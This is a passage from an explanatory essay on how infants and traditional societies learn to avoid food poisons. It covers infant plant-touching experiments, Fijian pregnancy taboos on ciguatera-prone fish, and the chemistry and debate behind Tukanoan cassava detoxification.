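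Forty-five of the 47 infants took longer to touch the plants than the human-made objects. The difference appeared with the first object they saw. Infants took an average of 15.3 seconds to touch that object if it was a real plant, 10.5 seconds if it was an artificial plant, and 3.8 seconds if it was a human-made object. In a third of the trials with plants, they never touched the leaves. The youngest infants hesitated as much as the oldest.

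Familiarity and a distrust of natural things do not seem to explain why infants were slow to touch plants. Wertz and Wynn showed another 44 infants the same made objects along with a lamp, a spoon and two seashells. If infants had reached for the made objects sooner only because they were newer and more interesting, they should have been slower to touch the lamp and the spoon. If they distrusted anything people had not made, they should have been slower to touch the shells. Instead, they reached for the lamp, spoon and shells a little sooner than for the new objects.

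In a questionnaire, parents who often stopped their infants from touching plants had infants who waited no longer than others, which doesn't support the idea that parents teach the caution this way. But infants who had more often seen their parents caring for plants did wait longer. An eight-month-old has had time to notice that adults treat potted plants differently from toys. The result suggests that experience already affects the hesitation at this age, so the experiment cannot show how much of it is inborn.

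Wertz and Wynn think the infants held back from touching the plants but were not afraid of them. The caution is also indiscriminate, since basil and parsley are harmless. *Early Plant Learning in Fiji* (McNamara and Wertz, 2021) describes later experiments in which infants avoided harmless-looking plants about as much as plants with sharp thorns. That makes sense if a plant's appearance is a poor guide to whether it is poisonous. But a child who never got over this caution would starve, like the eater in the valley with forty-nine good foods, so something has to show the child which plants are safe to eat.

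It is unclear how much the hesitation protects babies at home. Wertz and Wynn suggest that it may give an adult time to step in, but they did not test this outside the laboratory. They note that plants account for roughly a tenth of calls to poison centres in the United States and Germany, and that few plant poisonings of young children cause serious harm. The babies' caution could be one reason serious harm is rare, but so could watchful parents and the lack of deadly plants in most homes.

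### Watching what adults eat

Infants aged 8 to 18 months looked at adults more before touching plants than before touching other objects in a 2019 experiment by Elsner and Wertz, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Protective Behavioral Strategies*. The adult in front of them did not react, so the experiment could not show whether infants act on what they see in an adult's face. McNamara and Wertz came closer to testing this in a later experiment, reporting that German infants were less reluctant to touch plants after watching an adult touch them.

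A plant that is safe to touch may still be dangerous to eat. In *Selective Social Learning of Plant Edibility in 6- and 18-Month-Old Infants*, also from 2014, Wertz and Wynn tested whether infants who see an adult eating connect eating with plants in particular. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Tiny Foragers*, the researchers built a realistic artificial potted plant and a second object that had leaves but did not look like a plant. Dried plums hung from one and dried apricots from the other.

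While an 18-month-old watched, an adult put a fruit from a plant and a fruit from another object in their mouth. An experimenter then held out both kinds of fruit and asked the toddler which one they could eat. Although the toddlers had seen the adult eat both, more of them chose the fruit from the plant. Toddlers who had seen the adult put the fruits behind an ear, or only look at them, showed no such preference, so the choice was not just a liking for plants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Infants Know Plants Provide Food*.

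The researchers measured where six-month-olds looked, not what they chose, as these infants had eaten little or no solid food. The infants looked longer when the adult ate fruit from the man-made object, which the researchers interpreted as surprise. The psychologist Frank Keil, who was not involved in the work, told the Yale Daily News that humans may be biologically prepared to learn about plants, but that the work raises questions about the mechanisms behind such a bias. Looking times are also hard to interpret, since a baby may stare at something for many reasons. Scholars have long worried about this problem, and Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2025) collected 76 studies of infants' reasoning, with 1,899 infants in all, to examine it.

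The result with toddlers has not held up well. The group that had seen the adult eat contained only 16 infants. Russell (2022), in *Error Management in Learning and Generalisation*, repeated this part of the study in Berlin with the same two objects, under Wertz's supervision. In the first attempt, 19 of 39 toddlers became upset or would not choose, and only eight of the remaining 20 chose the plant's fruit. Russell then darkened the stage so that the lighting drew attention to the objects, and had the same person question every toddler. This time only six dropped out, but still just nine of 20 chose the plant's fruit.

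If three-quarters of toddlers favoured the plant's fruit, about 30 of these 40 should have chosen it, but only 17 did. Russell also tried the looking test on 17 toddlers before the Covid-19 pandemic ended the work early. They watched for an average of 13.8 seconds when the adult ate from the plant and 13.6 seconds when the adult ate from the other object.

Russell suggests that the choice task may be the problem, because other laboratories have had trouble replicating other infant studies that used it. German toddlers may also respond differently from American ones to a stranger's question. Rioux and Wertz did replicate the six-month-olds' result in 2022. But it would be strange for infants to have a bias at six months and lose it a year later, so the claim that they link eating with plants in particular is doubtful for now.

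The simpler claim that young children learn what to eat by watching others has better support. In *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food*, Mura Paroche, Caton and colleagues (2017) reviewed 48 papers on children up to the age of three and concluded that imitating other people's eating plays an important role. They also cite a finding that children under two accept new foods more readily than older children do, which is reasonable because adults choose nearly everything a child eats at that age.

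Toddlers can also apply what they have seen to a new plant. In a 2019 experiment by Wertz and Wynn, 18-month-olds watched an adult eat from one plant and then chose between two others. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Can I Eat That Too?* reports that about two-thirds reached for the one that resembled the adult's plant. Generalizing in this way means a child doesn't have to see an adult eat from every plant, but it is dangerous if a poisonous plant looks like an edible one.

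All these experiments are about learning that something is safe. Russell had planned to test the opposite, with an adult showing disgust at both fruits to see whether toddlers would avoid the plant's fruit in particular, but dropped the plan when the original result failed to replicate. A child who eats only what they have seen adults eat may never need to know what is poisonous. Once children gather their own food, a warning can save them from a poisonous plant they have never seen anyone eat.

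### Children who grow up among plants

Most of the infants in these studies lived in American or German towns, where plants are mainly decoration. McNamara and Wertz ran a similar touching test on Kadavu, a Fijian island where families grow most of their own food. They tested every child under four in three villages, a total of 33 children between six months and almost four years old. The ten objects included cuttings from a mango tree and a coconut palm, two artificial plants, a cooking pot, a spoon and shells.

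The children showed clear reluctance towards only one plant, a plastic one unlike anything that grows nearby. They took about 10.5 seconds on average to touch it, about 3.5 seconds longer than they took to touch the mango cutting or the spoon. With so few children, the test could easily have missed a milder reluctance towards the coconut or the other artificial plant. Still, the children were not wary of all plants. McNamara and Wertz think that familiarity is a proxy for having seen adults handle a plant safely. Familiarity alone would be a bad reason to touch a plant, since a child may pass a poisonous shrub every day.

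The Fijian children looked at adults most before touching the cooking pot, and they did not look more before touching plants. Fijian villagers cook and sit on the floor, where babies can reach hot pots, and parents told the researchers that they warn children about hot things. So children may look up before touching whatever adults have warned them about. Warnings cannot fully explain the German results, though, because German infants whose parents often stopped them from touching plants did not look up more than others.

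Evidence from rural Zambia is mixed. For *Preverbal infants produce more protophones with artificial objects compared to natural objects*, Gibson, Somogyi and colleagues (2023) filmed 58 infants aged 4 to 18 months at home, mainly to study their early speech sounds. When infants could reach both natural objects and household items or toys, they chose the household items and toys more often. When they used an object to interact with someone, they looked at that person 80% of the time if the object was natural and 67% of the time if it was a household item. That fits the idea of caution, but the natural objects included stones as well as leaves, and the infants were already holding them.

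### Fish poisoning on Yasawa Island

The best-known study of how people avoid dangerous food through inherited rules, *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010), comes from another Fijian island, Yasawa. It covers three villages of 100 to 250 people, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some of these fish cause ciguatera poisoning. The poison comes from a microscopic organism that lives on seaweed, and it builds up as larger fish eat smaller ones, so large predators are usually the most dangerous. It causes diarrhoea and nerve symptoms such as tingling, which can last for months, and it occasionally kills. The poison can also harm an unborn child and reach a nursing baby through breast milk.

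The villagers have food taboos for women who are pregnant or breastfeeding. A food taboo is a shared rule against eating something, and people believe that breaking it brings social or supernatural punishment. To find out which foods the taboos cover, Henrich and Henrich asked mothers to list forbidden foods from memory, then went through a checklist of 17 foods ranging from the most toxic sea animals to fruit, yams and cassava.

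More than 87% of the women named the same five animals as taboo in pregnancy: moray eels, barracuda, rock cod, sharks and sea turtles. The first three are the fish most likely to carry ciguatera, and sharks and turtles are moderately toxic. When women listed taboo foods from memory, most also named red snapper, another highly toxic fish. Fewer than 5% said that staples such as yams and cassava were taboo.

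The villagers eat all five animals at other times and prize turtles and moray eels. Most individual fish of the tabooed kinds carry too little poison to make anyone ill, so giving them up for good would mean losing a lot of food to prevent an occasional illness. Under the taboo, women give them up only while a child could be harmed too. During breastfeeding, when mothers need more food, most women no longer considered turtles taboo, and only a slim majority still considered sharks taboo.

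Henrich and Henrich tested whether women suffered fish poisoning less often while the taboos applied. They interviewed 75 women about their lives, including 269 pregnancies, and calculated how often the women had been poisoned in different periods.

| Period | Poisonings per woman per year | Compared with other adult years |
|---|---|---|
| Adult years when neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0% | |
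| Pregnancy | 4.3% | 39% lower |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8% | 31% lower |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7% | 61% lower |

The 30% reduction for pregnancy in Henrich and Henrich's summary matches the last 28 weeks, not the whole pregnancy, for which the reduction is 39%. The 30% figure is the better one to use because many women feel too sick to eat any fish in the first three months, so part of the 39% reduction comes from nausea.

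These percentages rest on few poisonings. The women spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant, or about 200 years in total. At the rates in the table, they would have had roughly nine poisonings during pregnancy, compared with 14 at the ordinary rate. The same calculation for breastfeeding gives about ten instead of 25. These figures are approximate because the published rates are averages across women. Henrich and Henrich found that the differences were too large to attribute to chance, but a few forgotten or misremembered illnesses could noticeably change the size of those differences. For example, a woman might blame pregnancy for an upset stomach caused by fish poisoning.

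Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that the figures do not prove that the taboos caused the lower rates. Almost everyone keeps the taboos, so there are too few women who ignore them to serve as a comparison. Pregnant and nursing women may differ in other ways, such as how much fish they eat or who catches it. They are also younger on average than women in the rest of adulthood, which includes old age.

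The breastfeeding figure is hard to interpret because women's poisoning rate is lowest in this period, even though they drop some of the taboos after the birth. Henrich and Henrich suggest that women's resistance to the poison improves after pregnancy and that they still avoid the most dangerous fish. They also point out that nursing mothers eat more and report craving fish, which should lead to more poisonings. This is a fair argument against the idea that these women are poisoned less because they eat less fish. But if resistance changes by itself, some of the 61% reduction is not due to taboos.

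The taboos probably prevent some poisonings, since women who eat fewer of the most toxic fish should be poisoned less often, but how many is uncertain. The women's poisoning rates also do not show how many babies the taboos protected, even though protecting babies is the main reason to think the taboos are useful.

### Mothers, elders and wise women

Fish poisoning on Yasawa is common and people usually survive it, unlike poisoning from the single fatal food in the valley. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% had been poisoned at least once, and those people had been poisoned about twice on average. The worst symptoms typically lasted a week. At a rate of 7% a year, a village with 150 adults would have about ten cases annually, so many survivors can say what they ate. People could have worked out which fish are risky without anyone dying.

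One woman would still find this hard to learn from her own meals. Most morays do her no harm, so her experience would mostly suggest they are safe. Harm to an unborn child is even harder to trace, because a woman has only a few pregnancies and they can fail for many reasons. A village that combines the experience of many women over several generations has a much better chance of noticing a pattern.

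When Henrich and Henrich asked 44 women how they had learned the taboos, fewer than 5% mentioned their own experience, and all of those women had also learned from others. Most named their mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a third mentioned elders outside their close family, and nearly a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, or "wise women", respected women who know about medicine, birth and child care. Nobody appoints them, so the researchers asked everyone over the age of seven in two villages which women were *yalewa vuku*.

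The villagers largely agreed on whom to name. They named 61 people at least once and never mentioned 111 of their neighbours. Only three people received more than 25 nominations, and one woman received 60, almost twice as many as the next person. Older women received more nominations, as did women whom others had named as experts on medicinal plants.

Henrich and Henrich explain this with a two-step model of learning. A girl first copies her family, because they are close by and want her to do well. Later she compares what she learned with what others do, and changes her mind if someone who seems to be doing better does something different. She cannot directly check most of what other people know, so she relies on clues such as age, skill, health and prestige, the respect people freely give to those they admire. When nearly everyone already follows the best available rules, her family's rules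 usually match the wise woman's, so she has little to change. That would explain why most women on Yasawa learned from relatives.

The second step matters because daughters sometimes fail to learn a taboo from their mothers. Suppose one daughter in twenty fails to learn the moray taboo this way, and nobody corrects her. Only about 60% of women would still know it after ten generations, and about 21% after thirty. If a third of the women who missed it learned it later from a wise woman, the share who know it would settle at about 91%. Even this limited correction would keep the taboo common, provided that the wise women have it right.

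Henrich and Henrich note that the process works only if the women whom others admire tend to have better ideas. Their interviews show whom people admire, but not whether those women's advice about fish is more accurate than anyone else's. A woman whom 60 people consider wise could spread a mistake as easily as a good rule. Age provides a modest check, since an old woman with living children has not followed advice that killed her or all of her children.

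The interviews also describe how women learn the taboos now, but not how the taboos began. The taboos may be fairly old, since Henrich and Henrich cite an anthropologist who recorded pregnancy taboos on turtles and morays, under the same Fijian name, at the opposite end of Fiji in the early 1930s. But the villagers had no record of the first women who avoided these animals, so nobody can tell whether those women noticed sick babies, imitated a healthy neighbour, or had some other reason.

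Learning mainly from relatives and sometimes from respected elders extends beyond taboos and beyond women. When McNamara and Wertz asked villagers on Kadavu who had taught them to farm, 22 named their fathers, eight named elders and four named grandfathers. These answers match the first step of the model, but they do not show whether learners later turn to the most successful farmers.

### Harmless foods that become taboo

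On Yasawa, between 13% and 37% of women also reported pregnancy taboos on octopus, porcupine fish, freshwater eels, spices or the meat of land animals. Some of these taboos have plausible reasons. Parts of the porcupine fish are extremely toxic unless prepared skillfully, and some women said spices upset nursing babies. But freshwater eels are not toxic, and Henrich and Henrich think women avoid them because they resemble morays.

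When asked how similar various animals were, 55 adult villagers considered freshwater eels much closer to morays than to any of the others. A woman who knows that morays are taboo, but has heard conflicting things about freshwater eels, may assume from the resemblance that they are taboo too. If so, the women who avoid freshwater eels should be those who received less clear teaching in general, and they should also disagree more with their neighbours about other foods. They disagreed only slightly more, matching the majority's answers about the other 16 foods 87% of the time, compared with 93% for women who did not report the eel taboo.

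That difference may have a simpler explanation. Some people tend to say yes when an interviewer reads out a list. A woman with that tendency would call freshwater eels taboo, along with a larger number of harmless foods, whatever she had learned about morays. The villagers' similarity ratings make Henrich and Henrich's account plausible, but they do not show that any particular woman reasoned this way.

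Octopus needs a different explanation because it does not resemble any of the tabooed fish. When the researchers asked 140 adults how they classify octopus and squid, 44% called them fish, 39% put them with other animals, and 15% did not know. Henrich and Henrich suggest that people are wary of an animal that fits no familiar group because they cannot use what they know about a group to guess its properties. Every woman who reported a meat taboo named pigs, and only one also named cows. The researchers suspect that people are quick to accept rules against meat because it often carries disease. These explanations are more speculative than the account of the fish taboos because they came from observing a few foods in one place.

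Russell found some experimental evidence that people extend warnings about food further than reassurances. Adults who learned that one food was toxic applied this to similar foods more readily than adults who learned that one was edible, but only when they were most uncertain. Children showed no such difference. In a memory test, people also mistook safe foods for toxic ones more often than the reverse. Avoiding a safe food is usually the less harmful mistake for a woman with other fish to eat, as it is for a rat with plenty of other food.

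A mistaken pregnancy taboo is also hard to detect. A woman who gives up freshwater eels and has a healthy baby may credit the taboo. She can eat eels again when the taboo no longer applies and feel well, but she still won't know whether they would have been safe while she was pregnant.

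## How Amazonian peoples make bitter cassava safe

Fijian women can give up barracuda and moray eels for a few months because they have other things to eat, but people who live on a poisonous root have to make it safe. Cassava, also called manioc, is a shrub with starchy roots that people on the southern edge of the Amazon basin domesticated about 10,000 years ago (Wooding and Peña, *Cassava*, 2024). It is now the world's fourth most important staple crop, after maize, rice and wheat. Some varieties contain enough cyanide to kill, yet the Tukanoans, an indigenous people of the Colombian Amazon, eat them as their staple food. They rely on a detoxification tradition, an inherited sequence of steps for making a poisonous food safe. The process clearly removes most of the poison, but researchers disagree about why people keep following it and about whether they have to take some of the steps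 on trust.

### How the root releases cyanide

An undamaged cassava root contains almost no free cyanide. Its cells contain linamarin, a compound in which a sugar is joined to a small molecule that carries cyanide. They also contain linamarase, an enzyme that breaks linamarin apart. The linamarin sits in storage compartments inside the cell and the enzyme sits in the cell wall, so the two do not meet until something damages the root. Schrenk, Bignami and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, describe what happens then:

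1. Chewing or grinding breaks the cells open, and linamarin mixes with linamarase.
2. The enzyme splits linamarin into glucose and acetone cyanohydrin, an unstable compound.
3. The acetone cyanohydrin breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide, either by itself or faster with the help of a second enzyme.

The reaction that releases hydrogen cyanide protects the plant from animals that chew it, but it also lets people remove the poison. Hydrogen cyanide boils at about 26°C and mixes completely with water, so it can evaporate into warm air or wash away. If people damage the root long before they eat it, much of the cyanide escapes first.

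Reported lethal doses of cyanide range from 0.5 to 3.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 35 to 245 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person. *Naturally Occurring Plant Food Toxicants and the Role of Food Processing Methods* reports 310 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram of bitter cassava flesh and 38 milligrams per kilogram of sweet cassava flesh. At those levels, that person would have to eat about 110 to 790 grams of raw bitter root, or 0.9 to 6.4 kilograms of raw sweet root, to get a lethal dose. These figures are rough because cyanide content can vary greatly among roots of the same kind.

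A healthy 70-kilogram adult gets rid of about 4.2 milligrams of cyanide an hour, mostly by turning it into thiocyanate, which is far less poisonous. This requires sulphur, which comes mainly from protein in the diet. But large amounts of thiocyanate hinder the thyroid gland from taking up iodine and may contribute to goitre, a swelling of the neck, in people who get too little iodine. Someone can therefore feel well after every meal of cassava and still be harmed over the years.

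### Why cooking the whole root works poorly

Boiling or baking fresh roots usually leaves at least half of the cyanide, according to Schrenk and colleagues. Heat destroys the enzyme before it has broken down much of the linamarin, which is fairly stable. In a whole root, most cells are still intact when the heat reaches them, so the enzyme and the linamarin hardly mix. Some of the linamarin a person swallows leaves the body unchanged in the urine, and gut bacteria probably release cyanide from some of the rest.

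Destroying the enzyme makes the poison act more slowly. In an experiment that Schrenk and colleagues describe, 12 volunteers ate several foods on different occasions, each portion containing 6.8 milligrams of bound cyanide. The cyanide in their blood peaked at an average of 15.5 micromoles per litre after raw apricot kernels, but at only 1.4 after persipan, a paste made from such kernels using heat. Raw cassava gave the highest average peak, at 17.

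The same thing probably happens with cassava, although the experiment did not include cooked roots. If so, a boiled bitter root is less likely than a raw one to make someone ill straight after a meal, even if it still contains half of its poison, so cooking would reduce this warning more than it reduces the danger. This matters less with sweet varieties, which contain so little cyanide that people can eat them after peeling and boiling.

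### From root to bread

Tukanoan women first scrape the peel off the roots. In bitter cassava, the peel contains about twice as much cyanide per kilogram as the flesh. They then grate the roots, which breaks open the cells and starts the reaction. They wash and squeeze the mash to separate it into liquid, starch and fibre, and much of the cyanide goes into the liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink. The starch and fibre rest for another two days before the women bake them into bread.

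Wooding and Peña saw similar methods in the Peruvian Amazon. People there used to grate cassava on boards studded with fish teeth or chips of rock, and now mostly use a rough sheet of tin. They rinse the shreds in baskets, repeatedly squeezing and draining them, then dry or cook the pulp.

The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide in Tukanoan cassava during processing and found that it fell at every stage until hardly any was left. Measurements on two kinds of Brazilian cassava flour roughly indicate how much each step can contribute. Both methods include grinding, pressing and roasting, but one begins by soaking the roots in water for four days.

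| Stage | Flour from unsoaked roots (mg of cyanide per kg) | Flour from soaked roots (mg of cyanide per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh root | 160 | 321 |
| After four days in water | | 64 |
| After grinding | 149 | 50 |
| After pressing | 68 | 36 |
| After roasting | 5 | 9 |

Grinding the unsoaked roots starts the reaction but lowered the cyanide by only 7%, because the enzyme needs time to work and the cyanide must then be removed. Pressing removed more than half of what remained, and roasting removed most of the rest. In the other method, soaking the roots in water for four days removed 80% of the cyanide. Both flours were below the international limit of 10 milligrams per kilogram that *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots* cites for cassava flour.

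The final heating may be especially useful after the mash has turned sour. Acetone cyanohydrin breaks down slowly in acid, so a sour mash can still contain some, and heat helps to break it down. Heat also destroys the enzyme, but this no longer matters because most of the linamarin has already gone. The order of the steps is therefore important, since someone who baked the root before grating it would do the same work and remove much less of the poison.

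Tukanoans could avoid much of this trouble by growing sweet cassava. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, note that Tukanoans have milder varieties but grow mainly those high in cyanide. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* attributes this partly to higher yields, and reports that the women choose a variety mainly by which food they intend to make from it. The poison also keeps pests away. The women's extra work gives their families more to eat in a place where many other crops grow badly.

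### Acorns, cycads and wild potatoes

Cassava is only one of many poisonous plants that people have learned to eat. Johns and Kubo (1988), in *A Survey of Traditional Methods Employed for the Detoxification of Plant Foods*, searched ethnobotanical reports from around the world and found 216 species that people treat to remove poison or bitterness. The species belong to 65 families and include lichens, fungi and algae as well as flowering plants. Johns and Kubo sorted the treatments into seven kinds:

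- Heating can destroy a poison or turn it into something less harmful.
- Soaking or rinsing dissolves the poison and carries it off, especially if people keep changing the water.
- Fermentation lets microbes alter the poison, for example while the food lies buried in the ground or in a swamp.
- Adsorption means adding a substance such as clay, which binds the poison.
- Drying drives off poisons that evaporate.
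- Grating, pounding or freezing breaks up the plant's cells, which helps most of the other methods.
- Ash, lime or sour fruit makes the food more alkaline or acidic, which can break a poison down or help it dissolve.

People often combine several of these methods. The survey includes acorns, which contain bitter tannins, from North America, Japan, Persia and Sardinia. People in Australia treat poisonous cycad seeds, and people in the Andes and the Mediterranean treat lupin seeds. In East Java, villagers still make chips from a poisonous wild yam. *Traditional detoxification of wild yam (Dioscorea hispida Dennst) tuber in chips processing* compares methods from four places there.

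Most people who eat poisonous plants also have foods that need little or no treatment. Johns and Kubo suggest that they eat the poisonous ones because these are widespread, easy to recognise and reliable, and supply a lot of starch. A person who finds a way to eat acorns or cycad seeds gains a large supply of food that other animals mostly leave alone.

The survey shows how common these traditions are, but not how well they work. Johns and Kubo found that few researchers had measured how much poison remains after treatment, and they warn that a method may prevent sudden illness and still leave a harmful residue. They also call many cassava treatments "elaborate seemingly beyond necessity", because grating the root and waiting long enough should be sufficient. Some extra steps may have nothing to do with poison. Washing and squeezing, for example, also separate the starch from the fibre and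 produce the liquid for a drink.

### Henrich's argument for trusting tradition

Joseph Henrich, who also studied the fish taboos on Yasawa, uses Tukanoan cassava processing to argue that people often do better by copying their elders than by thinking for themselves. His argument appears in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, which reproduces much of a chapter from his book *The Secret of Our Success*.

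A girl learning to make cassava bread has hardly ever seen anyone with cyanide poisoning, because the process works. If it worked less well and some of her neighbours had goitre or trouble walking, she would still find it hard to identify cassava as the cause. The illness takes years to appear, everybody eats the root daily, and most people who eat it seem fine. A rat can connect illness with something it tasted a few hours earlier, but no animal, including humans, has a comparable ability to connect a stiff leg with bread eaten over ten years.

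Henrich then imagines a Tukanoan mother who tests which steps are necessary. She sensibly assumes that the work is meant to remove the bitter taste. She drops one step after another and finds that a much shorter method, such as boiling, removes the bitterness. Nobody has stomach pains or vomits. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day detoxifying cassava, so she now has hours more for her children. Years or decades later, the family develops symptoms of chronic poisoning.

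The mother formed a reasonable theory, tested it and got the result she expected, and everything she could observe in the first few years supported it. Her mistake was to assume that bitterness indicates all of the poison, when it indicates only part. Her neighbour stays healthy because she lets the mash rest, though she has never asked why she has to.

Henrich calls such a practice causally opaque, meaning that it works although its users cannot see or say why. He concludes that natural selection has favoured people who often put more faith in inherited practices than in their own judgement. As evidence, he cites experiments in which somebody opens a box to get a toy or snack and adds a few pointless actions, such as tapping the lid. Children and adults tend to copy the pointless actions, even when they are alone or the experimenter has told them to leave those actions out. Adults do it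 more than children if the box is hard enough to understand, and people in the Kalahari do it at least as much as Western students. These experiments show that people will copy steps they do not understand, but the steps take only seconds, so the experiments are weak evidence that someone would spend hours a day on work that seemed useless.

Henrich also needs to explain how a useful step could spread if nobody noticed its effect. In *Cultural Evolution*, Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich describe a young hunter who makes his arrows as long as the average of those used by the three most successful hunters he knows. If every generation does this, and people copy imperfectly, arrows gradually approach the best length, even if the hunters know nothing about aerodynamics. Cassava processing could have improved in the same way if people tended to copy healthy families.

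With a slow poison, though, this would be very gradual. Suppose that one in ten families who skip the resting step eventually has a seriously ill member, compared with one in fifty families who keep it. In a village with ten families of each kind, there is a 28% chance that nobody falls ill, which leaves the villagers nothing to notice or copy. In some other villages, the families with illness will happen to be the ones who keep the step. The better method would spread only on average, over many villages and generations, and only as long as families' methods still differed.

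### Sour bread

In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin, who study how ideas and traditions spread, doubt that Tukanoans need so much faith. They divide the process into two parts. The early steps are hard work, but they remove most of the cyanide, and anyone can see the benefit because the food stops being bitter and no longer makes people violently ill. Mercier and Morin agree with Henrich that one person would have trouble inventing these steps. But once a method exists, a learner can tell that it is useful.

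That leaves the two days of resting, which remove some of the remaining poison without any obvious benefit to health. Mercier and Morin wrote to Dufour to ask whether the wait changes the taste of the bread, and she replied that it does. The mash ferments, which gives the bread a flavour rather like sourdough and a more bread-like texture, both of which Tukanoans prefer. People often remarked on how well a particular woman made her bread. Dufour also described the last steps as "costly in time, but not effort", since the women only have to leave the mash alone.

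In Henrich's story, the mother checks whether the food is bitter, finds that it is not, and carries on with the short method. A real Tukanoan mother who skipped the resting would probably also notice that her bread had the wrong taste and texture, and her family would probably complain within the week. That would give her a good reason to go back to the old method, even if she knew nothing about the slow poison and had no special respect for her ancestors.

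Mercier and Morin make a small mistake in placing the resting after boiling. In the process Henrich describes, the women boil only the liquid, and the solids stay raw until they are made into bread. So grating, washing and squeezing must remove most of the bitterness from the bread. This does not weaken the main argument, because a cook can taste the benefit of those steps too.

Mercier and Morin concede that Tukanoans may like sour bread because they grew up with it. People everywhere tend to think their own food is the best. Tukanoans might first have let the mash rest because everyone else did, and only then have come to enjoy the result. Henrich gives chilli peppers as an example of how this can happen. They burn the mouth and babies dislike them, but children in the Mexican highlands gradually learn to enjoy them because they want to be like the people they admire.

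They propose a test in which researchers bake bread from rested and unrested cassava and offer both to people from various cultures. If most people preferred the rested bread, taste could explain both why someone first let the mash rest and why the practice continued. If only people who had grown up with sour bread preferred it, something other than taste would have to explain how the practice began.

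Even then, taste could explain why the practice lasts. A woman who has learned to like sour bread will make it for the flavour, however the practice began. Her preference protects her from slow cyanide poisoning about as well as blind trust in tradition would, unless she can get the same flavour from a quicker method that leaves the cyanide in.

Both sides accept that people inherit the method, that no Tukanoan needs to know the chemistry, and that the slow harm is hard to trace. They disagree about why people keep the final step. Henrich thinks it is because people trust tradition, while Mercier and Morin think it is because people like the bread. Dufour's answer is good evidence that women have an immediate reason to let the mash rest. But it is one researcher's recollection of what people said, and nobody appears to have asked Tukanoan women to skip the step and explain why they would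 or would not.

Amazonian farmers do know something about the danger. Wooding and Peña found more than 70 varieties of cassava in Peruvian gardens, and the growers knew which ones they had to shred and rinse and which they could cook straight away. They deliberately bred varieties for different purposes. But they cannot easily tell that bread with no bitter taste might still harm someone after years of eating it.

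### Is this a case against reason?

In *Reason isn't magic* (2019), Ben Hoffman objects to how many readers have taken Henrich's example, as a general warning against changing traditions one does not understand. People who dropped the traditional steps when cassava reached Africa did poison themselves, as the next section describes, but Hoffman points out that they also saved a great deal of labour and that the crop fed people where little else would grow. To decide whether they were worse off overall, one would have to weigh the illness against the labour saved and the hunger prevented.

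If a woman's working day lasts 12 hours, a quarter of it comes to about 1,100 hours a year. Safety does not account for all of this time, because making bread would require grating and baking even if the cassava contained no cyanide.

Hoffman also thinks the comparison is unfair to reasoning, because it sets a little thinking by people busy feeding themselves against centuries of accumulated trial and error. Henrich's imaginary mother stops once the bitterness has gone, but someone seriously investigating the process might ask what else the old steps could be for. Cassava is also a hand-picked example. A poison that acts slowly, has no taste in small amounts and sickens only some people is about as hard a problem as reasoning could face, so failure here is weak evidence of how well reasoning works elsewhere.

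These are fair objections to the general warning, but they do not solve the mother's problem. More thought would not have helped her, because she could get the information she needed only after her children had been eating the bread for a long time. She would have done better to consider that a step might have a purpose she could not detect, and that she would find out too late if she was wrong. This is a stronger reason to keep an easy step, such as leaving mash in a basket for two days, than to keep one that takes hours every day.

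In the discussion of Hoffman's essay, one reader argued that "cultural evolution" is too grand a name for what happened. The reader's view was that Amazonians experimented deliberately, watched the results and taught their children what worked, and that some of the reasons were lost because a recipe is easier to remember than all the failed attempts behind it. The reader also suggested that Amazonians might have evolved a higher tolerance for cyanide, which would also explain why they seem to escape chronic poisoning. This is only a guess, and it is unnecessary because properly processed cassava contains little cyanide.

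The idea that people once knew why a practice worked and later forgot is plausible but very hard to check, because a thousand years later the practice can look exactly like one that nobody ever understood.

### Faster wheels and Hadza bows

Experiments can at least show whether people can improve something without understanding it. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) asked participants to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that participants could slide in or out. Two things affected the speed. Weights close to the hub made the wheel easier to set spinning, and an off-centre balance could give it a push at the start. Each participant had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person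 in a chain of five.

Participants also took a test of how well they understood the wheel, in which they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. In five pairs the wheels differed in how far the weights were from the hub, and in the other five in where the centre of mass was. The wheels became faster from one person in a chain to the next, but the test scores did not improve.

In some of the chains, participants also wrote down their theory of what made the wheel fast and passed it on. Derex and colleagues found that this did not noticeably speed up improvement. Most people's theories covered only one of the two effects. Those who inherited such a theory tried a narrower range of arrangements, and the theory influenced their own understanding of the wheel. A wrong or incomplete explanation can thus make a learner try a narrower range of options than no explanation would.

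However, when Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), understanding improved along with the wheels in their chains. So people can probably improve a device with little understanding, but they may not usually do so, and understanding may still help.

The wheel also differs from cassava in how quickly people learn whether a change worked. Participants learned their wheel's speed within seconds, so they could keep a good arrangement and abandon a bad one. Bitterness and sour flavour give a cook similar feedback, but slow poisoning can take years to show. The experiment did not test such delayed feedback, so it fits Mercier and Morin's account, in which cooks keep whatever tastes better, at least as well as it fits Henrich's.

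People who make traditional tools for a living may understand them better than experiment participants understand a wheel they have just encountered. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study of this question in which Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who depend on bows for hunting. Making a bow involves trade-offs, and the researchers compared the men's beliefs about them with engineers' findings.

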